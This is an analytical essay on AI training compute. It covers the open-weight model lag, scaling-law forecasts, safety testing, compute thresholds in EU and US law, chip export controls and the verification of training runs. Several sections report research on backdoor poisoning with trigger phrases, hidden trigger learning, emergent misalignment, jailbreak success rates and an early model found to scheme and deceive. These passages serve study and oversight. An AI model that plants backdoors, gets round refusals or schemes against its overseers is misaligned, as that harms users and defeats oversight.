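The gap between open-weight and closed models can be used to test what can be trained without a frontier cluster. It is usually measured as the time an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's report, updated in September 2026, puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also cites an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

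These delays are too short for compute to be the only thing that matters. The training compute of notable models grows about 4.3-fold a year, so in 93 days it grows by a factor of

4.3^(93/365) ≈ 1.45

If ability depended only on compute, a model 93 days behind would need about two-thirds as much compute as the leader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough, since V4-Pro is older than Kimi K3.1 Pro and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra probably includes post-training. Even so, better methods and learning from the leaders must make up for a large part of the difference in compute. Amazon's position also supports this, since it is one of the five largest owners of AI compute but its model was almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's.

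It is less clear whether followers are getting closer. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such projections have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on a popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin didn't take the date seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout.

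The choice of benchmark also affects the result. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one fixed set of tests for all models, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. But they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its revenue. These comparisons all exclude the leading companies' unreleased models, so the real gap may be longer.

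Developers behind the frontier still describe compute as a limit. In its late-2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. Arcee and the developers of TRANSIT describe similar constraints for start-ups and universities.

A steady lag of several months is what we would expect if followers depended on the leaders' discoveries. With tens of millions of dollars, published methods and perhaps a stronger model to learn from, a company can train a model that would have been among the best about half a year earlier. To move ahead of the leaders, it would also have to pay for the experiments that produce new discoveries, without the leaders' work to make up for having less compute.

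## Testing and studying models trained only once at full size

The leading developers' main advantage is their experiments, but they run few of them at full size. To choose the training data for MAI-Base-1, Microsoft trained several thousand models with at most 4 billion active parameters, and then trained the full model once. Developers therefore make decisions about their largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones, which affects safety as well as quality. A flaw that small models don't have may first appear after the developer has paid for the full run. Developers also can't tell from a single run how much of the result is due to chance.

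### What a ladder of small models can predict

The ladder in *MAI-Thinking-1* has eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The number of layers fixes the other dimensions, so all the models have similar proportions. Microsoft fits the curve L = A · C^(−α) + E, where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. Microsoft uses this curve mainly to compare designs, but the curve can also forecast the loss of a larger run.

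The forecast gets less certain with distance. At 150 tokens per parameter, a model with 4 billion active parameters takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is 440 times less than the main phase of MAI-Base-1. If the fitted α is off by 0.01, the forecast for the removable part of the loss is off by a factor of

440^0.01 ≈ 1.06

or 6%. Over a tenfold gap, the error would be about 2%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that estimating E introduces further error, and that a change in the data or the optimiser can change the curve itself.

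Small models also need careful tuning before their results fit a reliable curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then tested the curves on a model with 268 million. They couldn't fit a reliable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings (such as learning rates) at each size, but with 256 combinations the curve was accurate. They warn that even then, extrapolating compounds small errors.

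Microsoft found that even the ranking of two options can change with scale. Using an earlier generation of its model, it compared a data mixture that was about half computer code with one that emphasised science and mathematics. In tests with 5 billion active parameters, the science mixture did better on scientific text. With 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens, the science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it midway through training. The two large runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 90% of the compute used in the main phase of training MAI-Base-1, so few developers could run such a comparison.

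Microsoft suspects the cause was two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the other mixture. Microsoft now checks how a mixture's advantage changes with size, and for MAI-Base-1 the same candidate remained best when the team used 2.8 times as much compute. That increase is small compared with the remaining gap to the full run.

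The ladder measures loss on nearly 40 private collections of text. Code counts for half of the combined score. Science, mathematics, general knowledge and other languages make up the rest, and no category covers safety.

### From loss to abilities

Forecasting a model's loss helps with safety only if loss predicts what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, showed no clear trend or improved suddenly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the opposite, that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute. Predictability may depend on the task, but a developer can't know in advance whether a new dangerous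 ability will improve predictably.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to forecast how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve a set of problems. The forecasts were useful only if they included models trained with at least about 1/100 of that model's compute. If the same range applied to GPT-6 Astra, its developer would need a test model trained with at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1.

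### Poisoned and filtered training data

An attacker who publishes text on the web can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether larger models are harder to poison. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

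Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion tokens, they would make up about one token in 70 million. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that size, but the results give no reason to expect dilution to protect a larger model.

Other effects of poisoning do change with size:

- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested false preferences planted through public discussions, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the smallest model to follow instructions left about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.
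- Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law in the share of corrupted text, but the exponent changed with model size and during training.

Testing a suspicious dataset by itself can miss the danger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other names, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the clean examples let the model link the behaviour to the name instead of to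 the task. In another test, which used examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

Studies of data filtering also report different effects of scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that quality filters that help small models can lose their advantage with enough compute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing a subject from the training data works better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical text predicted such text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Both results can be true because the filters have different purposes.

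### Does misbehaviour follow a curve?

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort it takes to correct a given fault in models of different sizes. He models the effort as

B = a · N^α

where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, so it takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with model size. Canale registered his methods before analysing the results:

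| Fault to correct | Parameters | Exponent α for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers fooled by adversarial text | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 |
| Choosing false answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 |
| Stated preference for power, wealth or survival | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89, too uncertain to classify |

He also planted backdoors in models of five sizes. Training removed them within 128 to 256 examples when the defender knew the trigger, but the backdoors survived at four of the five sizes when the defender didn't.

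The low exponents are encouraging, but they may rise with model size. Suppose the total effort is N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.2, where N is size relative to the smallest model. On a log-log plot, the slope is about 0.5 near N = 1. At N = 1,000, the second term is larger than the first and the slope is 0.89, and it approaches 1.2 as N grows further. A developer who fitted only the small models would underestimate the effort needed for large ones. In Canale's data, the slopes for false answers and stated preferences did rise towards 1 at the larger sizes.

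Some faults hardly appear in small models. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only the models with 235 and 671 billion parameters showed the effect in both repeats. Llama 3.1 70B showed it clearly in one repeat and not in the other, so a developer with only one run could have drawn either conclusion.

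There is no general threshold at 200 billion parameters, however. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning on medical data made a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned in about 42% of its answers, compared with 0 to 9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Comparisons of finished models differ even on whether safety improves or worsens with size. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), safety improved with size in Google's Gemma models and worsened in the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. *aiXamine* (2026), which also covers Gemma, Qwen and Llama, found that safety levelled off at around 4 billion parameters and that post-training mattered more than size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more of it. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in generation 2.5 (1.94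 against 1.71), but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53).

The kind of mistake can change too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, its error would be mostly bias. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy.

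Loss follows a smooth curve because every model in a family learns the same task from similar data. Safety also depends on post-training, which developers change from one model to the next, so a curve from an earlier generation may not even correctly predict whether safety will improve or worsen. Tests on small models can reveal a problem, but not finding one there doesn't rule it out in the full model.

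### Testing while the model trains

Checkpoints let a developer test the full-size model before training ends. Checking the loss takes the least compute of these tests. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that the loss at any fixed fraction of a run follows a power law with the same exponent as the final loss. A developer could therefore use small runs to forecast the large model's loss after, say, 20% of its training. The law applies when all the runs use the same number of tokens per parameter. Most of Microsoft's design tests used far fewer tokens per parameter than the main run, so Microsoft would need separate small runs to make this forecast.

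Microsoft also used checkpoints to look for memorisation. For each data source, it measured how much of the improvement between two checkpoints came from tokens the model already predicted with near certainty. It then limited how often the most memorised sources could appear in mid-training.

Behaviour is harder to test during pre-training, because an unfinished base model only continues text and hasn't learned to act as an assistant. Developers can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint and test that, using a tiny fraction of the run's compute, but the result may not hold for the finished model. In Microsoft's comparison of data mixtures, a developer relying on a test in the first part of training would have picked the wrong mixture. Ordinary tests also miss backdoors, since a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

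Checkpoints are most informative during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein saved one every five steps and found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment at that point. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

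Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a similar use. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic also found that early versions followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because it had accidentally left a dataset out of their training. Testing unfinished versions let Anthropic correct these problems before release.

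Developers' safety policies also set when they must test models and add safeguards. The Anthropic policy in force in May 2025 called for a new assessment after six months of improvements to a finished model, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that includes gains from better algorithms. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" dangerous capabilities, and during development as well for models with "Critical" ones.

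### What Microsoft tested and what it left out

Microsoft began its safety work before training by filtering the whole corpus for unsafe material. During reinforcement learning, it gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke its safety policy, however good the answer was otherwise. This rule was necessary because the general reward model scored 88% of the answers that broke the policy at 3 or higher.

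Testers attacked successive versions of the model during development. In 15 rounds, they tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns of conversation, in 25 policy categories. Microsoft turned the successful attacks into new training data. In the categories it prioritized, the success rate of attacks fell by about 22% between the first tests and the final candidate. A separate Microsoft team and outside contractors found that the model gave answers in languages such as Yoruba and Burmese that it refused to give in English. Further training closed much of this gap.

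In the final tests, simple jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, and attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded 26.8% of the time. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 3.0% and 25.1%.

Microsoft put structured dangerous-capability evaluations out of scope for the release. These evaluations measure how much a model could help someone do things such as build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Microsoft did test whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but those tests don't measure how much it could help a user who gets past the refusals, or a thief who steals the weights and trains the refusals away.

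The internal testers also didn't test MAI-Thinking-1 with tools, although Microsoft had trained it to write and run code. None of this shows that the model is dangerous, but readers of the report can't tell how dangerous it would be without its safeguards.

### What outsiders can examine

Published weights allow the most thorough tests of a finished model. Researchers can measure its loss on any text, inspect its internal calculations, fine-tune it and run it without the developer's filters. Schreiber and Goldstein's tests on a 671-billion-parameter model depended on access to the weights. Renting enough GPUs to run a model the size of MAI-Base-1 costs about $165 an hour at list price.

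Researchers can't tell from a model's weights alone what data it was trained on or what it was like earlier in training. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, are an exception because their developers also published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser data. Souly and colleagues could therefore restart a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the middle of its training and try different mixtures of poisoned text without repeating the first half.

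Through an interface, outsiders can test a model's answers and sometimes fine-tune it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o this way. They couldn't get its intermediate checkpoints, so instead of stopping early they lowered the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Most interfaces also don't let users measure loss, so Microsoft compared its base model only with open ones. An interface may also include the provider's safety filters, as it did for the rival models in Microsoft's jailbreak tests. The results then describe the whole product rather than the model alone.

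Government institutes can sometimes see more. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected. The unprotected versions let the institutes test a system without its filters, but the developer still decides which versions to share and when, and the public may not see the results.

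Institutes can also train models themselves. Researchers from the UK institute worked on the 72 poisoned models with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The largest took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, 46,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Only the leading developers can run controlled training experiments anywhere near the size of their own models.

### How much compute goes to safety

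The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which pledged in 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by that July, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. The pledged amount would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute over time. Even if OpenAI had already secured as much in 2023 as it was using at the end of 2024, 20% of that would have been about 77,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of what it was using at the end of 2025.

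More recent figures cover single stages of training and leave out research. When Microsoft combined its three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1, general helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the fine-tuning examples but 2% of the tokens, because answers about science and code are much longer. Training compute is roughly proportional to tokens, so those examples took about 2% of the compute for that stage. In Canale's study of classifiers, making a model resistant to attack took compute equal to about 0.3% of that used for pre-training at the smallest model size and 0.03% at the largest.

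## Concentrated compute as a means of oversight and as a risk

Developers decide how much outsiders can see of their leading models, but they can't easily hide the hardware. Epoch AI followed the construction of Colossus 2 from satellite images, and its chips came through a supply chain with only a few companies at each step. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that facts like these make compute an unusually good point at which to govern AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while chips are physical goods. The argument relies on four properties of compute:

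- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer but can hardly stop people from copying a file.
- It is quantifiable, because the number of chips, their speed and their running time give a total that others can check.
- Few companies make the chips, so rules for a handful of firms reach nearly all of them.

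The first property holds best for the largest runs. A cluster that could train GPT-6 Astra in three months would need 260 to 510 megawatts. The cluster that trained MAI-Base-1 needed about 17 megawatts, which doesn't stand out among data centres. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, though they acknowledge that some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

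Control over compute could help governments see who is building what, steer chips towards particular uses, and enforce rules. The paper reports disagreement among its authors about which measures, if any, are desirable. One enforcement idea is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with other chips, so that buyers can run models but not train large ones. During MAI-Base-1's training, each GPU received roughly 90 gigabytes from other racks for every update. If its links outside the rack had carried only 1 gigabyte per second, these exchanges alone would have taken about eight months. But a method like DiLoCo, exchanging data once every 30 updates, would cut that to about eight days, so the limit might not work for long.

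### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act uses compute to decide which models need the closest supervision. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (European Commission, 2025). The Commission can also designate other models. Providers can contest the presumption by showing that a model's capabilities don't justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

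A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of expecting to cross it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this can happen while the provider is still planning the run, because developers have to reserve the compute in advance. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

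Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ training operations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A federal reporting rule under President Biden also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it.

At the speed of the MAI-Base-1 run, Microsoft's 8,192 GPUs would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 days of computation, at a cost of roughly $80 million at CoreWeave's list price. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than nine months and cost about $800 million.

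### How published models compare

For models with published designs, training compute can be estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For closed models, only outside estimates are available. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and Meta's reported total for Llama 3.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
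|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 / 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 / 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Apertus | 70 / 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| MAI-Base-1, with mid-training | 962 / 35 billion | 33.6 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 / 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |
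| GPT-4 | not published | not published | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 / 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| GPT-5 | not published | not published | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 660% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not published | not published | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9,400% |

Llama 3 405B has less than half as many parameters as MAI-Base-1 but took more than five times as much compute, because it is a dense model. The number of training tokens at which a model reaches the European line is

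tokens = 10²⁵ / (6 × active parameters)

A dense model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after 1.7 trillion training tokens. MAI-Base-1, with 35 billion active parameters, would have needed about 48 trillion. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more active parameters, so they would reach it sooner, at about 16 trillion and 17.5 trillion tokens respectively, and both have probably crossed it.

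However, under a recital of the AI Act (part of the explanatory text before the articles), the total includes not just pre-training but all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with only 3% more compute than its pre-training used. DeepSeek reported that post-training for its earlier V3.2 took more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, and the same proportion would put V4-Pro at about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

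MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model built on MAI-Base-1, would need another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on top of its base model's training to reach the threshold. If the computation for generating answers in reinforcement learning counts, Microsoft's largest job, with 4,864 GPUs, would add that much in two weeks at 20% utilisation or eight weeks at 5%. Outsiders can't tell whether the finished model reached the threshold without knowing how long that job ran and at what utilisation. Kimi K2 was almost certainly below the threshold, since its developer would have had to use more than twice as much compute on post-training as on pre-training to reach it.

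The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can also miss leading models. GPT-5 was one of the most capable models when it came out in August 2025, and its estimated compute was a third below the threshold.

### What a compute count misses

Each year, better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026, or about $3 million of GPU time at list price. A fixed compute threshold therefore comes to exclude models as capable as those it once covered.

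At the same time, growing budgets are bringing more models above the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep the number of supervised models manageable, even more models with the abilities of 2023's leaders will fall below it.

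Distillation creates another gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can use it to get comparable abilities with much less compute, which may keep a model below the threshold. The Act's wording covers the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't clearly cover the training of the model that generated it. A small model could therefore learn from one trained with hundreds of times as much compute, and the larger model's training might not count toward the threshold.

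Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. California's law adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original model, so a company can't avoid the law by starting from someone else's weights. The European guidelines hold a company that modifies a model responsible as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original compute, which ordinary fine-tuning never does. This spares small companies a heavy burden, but a change that takes little compute, such as training away a model's refusals, doesn't by itself bring the new version under supervision.

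None of these laws counts the compute that a model uses after training. A model can use more of it by producing a longer chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ with these methods, though the numbers are illustrative, not measured. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including this compute in the measure, but the amount depends on how people use the model. A developer can state the training total once, but a user can later increase the compute used on each question a hundredfold.

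### The case for keeping thresholds

Defenders accept most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect but practical proxy for risk, because it is objective and lets regulators act early. A developer has to know roughly how much compute a model will use before there is a model to test. The paper also says regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and notes that the Commission can change the European threshold without a full vote in Parliament. California's threshold stays in place until the legislature amends it, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

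Lennart Heim, a lead author on the 2024 paper, and Leonie Koessler have argued that a threshold should be a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and that tests of those models should then determine which precautions they need. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a provider can show that its model is harmless. It helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, because no one has to examine them. The EU can designate such a model, but only after someone has noticed it, and by then its weights may be public.

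The US federal government now uses capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level of capability at which a model is covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says that the National Security Agency will run the tests. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could nevertheless become the basis for more substantial oversight.

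Testing directly for dangerous abilities avoids the problems of distillation and better algorithms. But it comes after training, covers only the abilities that the tests look for, and in this case depends on developers taking part. Outsiders also can't judge the quality of a classified test. A compute threshold has nearly the opposite strengths, so using both would work better than using either alone.

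### Controls on chips and technology

Export controls are meant to keep compute from certain users altogether. US rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but policy has both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of licence refusal to case-by-case review, with conditions including a cap on volume and independent testing in the United States. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in May confirmed that exporters also need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there, even if the chips go to another country.

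Until November, Chinese companies could still rent such chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this exception. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

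Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to 750 H100s, about 300 GB200s, or 86 Rubin GPUs (little more than one rack). At Microsoft's efficiency, 300 GB200s would take 16 months to do the arithmetic for MAI-Base-1's main phase, so the rule covers much smaller clusters than developers normally use for such models.

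The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if a network lets them share work as one system. A Chinese company could try to rent smaller amounts of compute at many unconnected sites, but the sites would probably count as linked once it trained one model across them. The data centres' operators would have to notice this, which could be difficult if each saw only its own part of the work.

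The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that they will be passed on. US-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its category for exports of model weights. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. US policy therefore concentrates on chips, which are easier to control than model weights.

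Export controls can also reduce what governments can see. When a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data-centre operator can keep records and answer questions. If the developer switches to a domestic cluster of Huawei chips, as DeepSeek reportedly plans to for V5, US authorities lose both the records and their influence. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the limits of compute governance.

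China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to an export catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the prohibited items the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. In these examples, a system's purpose and training data matter more than the amount of compute behind it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also covers computing clusters and the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to models through an interface.

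### How outsiders could check a training run

Thresholds rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. An agreement between rival countries would need stronger evidence, and how strong depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify limits, with outright bans that start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest ban would have prohibited every model in the table above, while the highest would have allowed even GPT-6 Astra. Two of the proposals also cap cluster speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. Microsoft's 8,192 GPUs are rated at 2 × 10¹⁹, between the two caps.

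To track where advanced chips are, a registry would record each one when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them, and it needs no new technology. The registry would miss chips already smuggled or sold without records, and it wouldn't show how owners use the chips it does record.

A location check can test whether a chip is still where the registry says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The speed of light in fibre limits how far away the chip can be:

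greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. Its owner can delay the answer but not speed it up, so cheating only makes the chip look farther away, unless someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips, so the method is close to usable. It doesn't help against remote rental, though, because the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

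*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries in which data centres list each job, its size, and whether it was training or running a model. Operators could start such registries soon, since cloud companies already keep similar records. However, the paper warns that an operator could probably fake both the list and the simple chip measurements that go with it.

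**Repeating part of the run.** A stronger kind of record is a training transcript, which contains the data, settings, random seeds and regular checkpoints. An inspector picks a segment at random, starts from its first checkpoint, repeats the updates and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

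1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of a training run's segments are reported falsely, repeating 22 segments chosen at random gives a 90% chance of catching at least one false report. If MAI-Base-1's 224,000 updates were divided into segments of 1,000, each segment would take two hours to repeat on the original cluster, and repeating 22 would amount to a tenth of the run. With segments of 100 updates, repeating 22 would amount to 1% of the run, but the developer would have to keep 2,240 checkpoints of 11.5 terabytes each, or 26 petabytes in all.

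Microsoft's exact repeatability shows the calculation can work at this size, but only on matching hardware and software. An inspector would therefore need the developer's own cluster or a very similar one. The inspector would also see the weights and the data, which no developer wants a rival country to have. The method is better at catching large deceptions than small ones. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiments would fit easily into one batch, so a developer could hide them in a single update. Repeating segments is technically plausible, but there is no public example of outsiders doing it for a run near this scale.

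A valid transcript proves that a declared run took place, but to rule out hidden runs, inspectors have to account for nearly all the chips' time. If they missed 1% of Colossus 2's capacity, that would be about 15,000 H100s, enough to repeat MAI-Base-1's main training phase in less than a month, though reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than a year. Inspectors can therefore enforce a high compute limit with fairly rough accounting, while a low limit requires almost complete knowledge of every large site.

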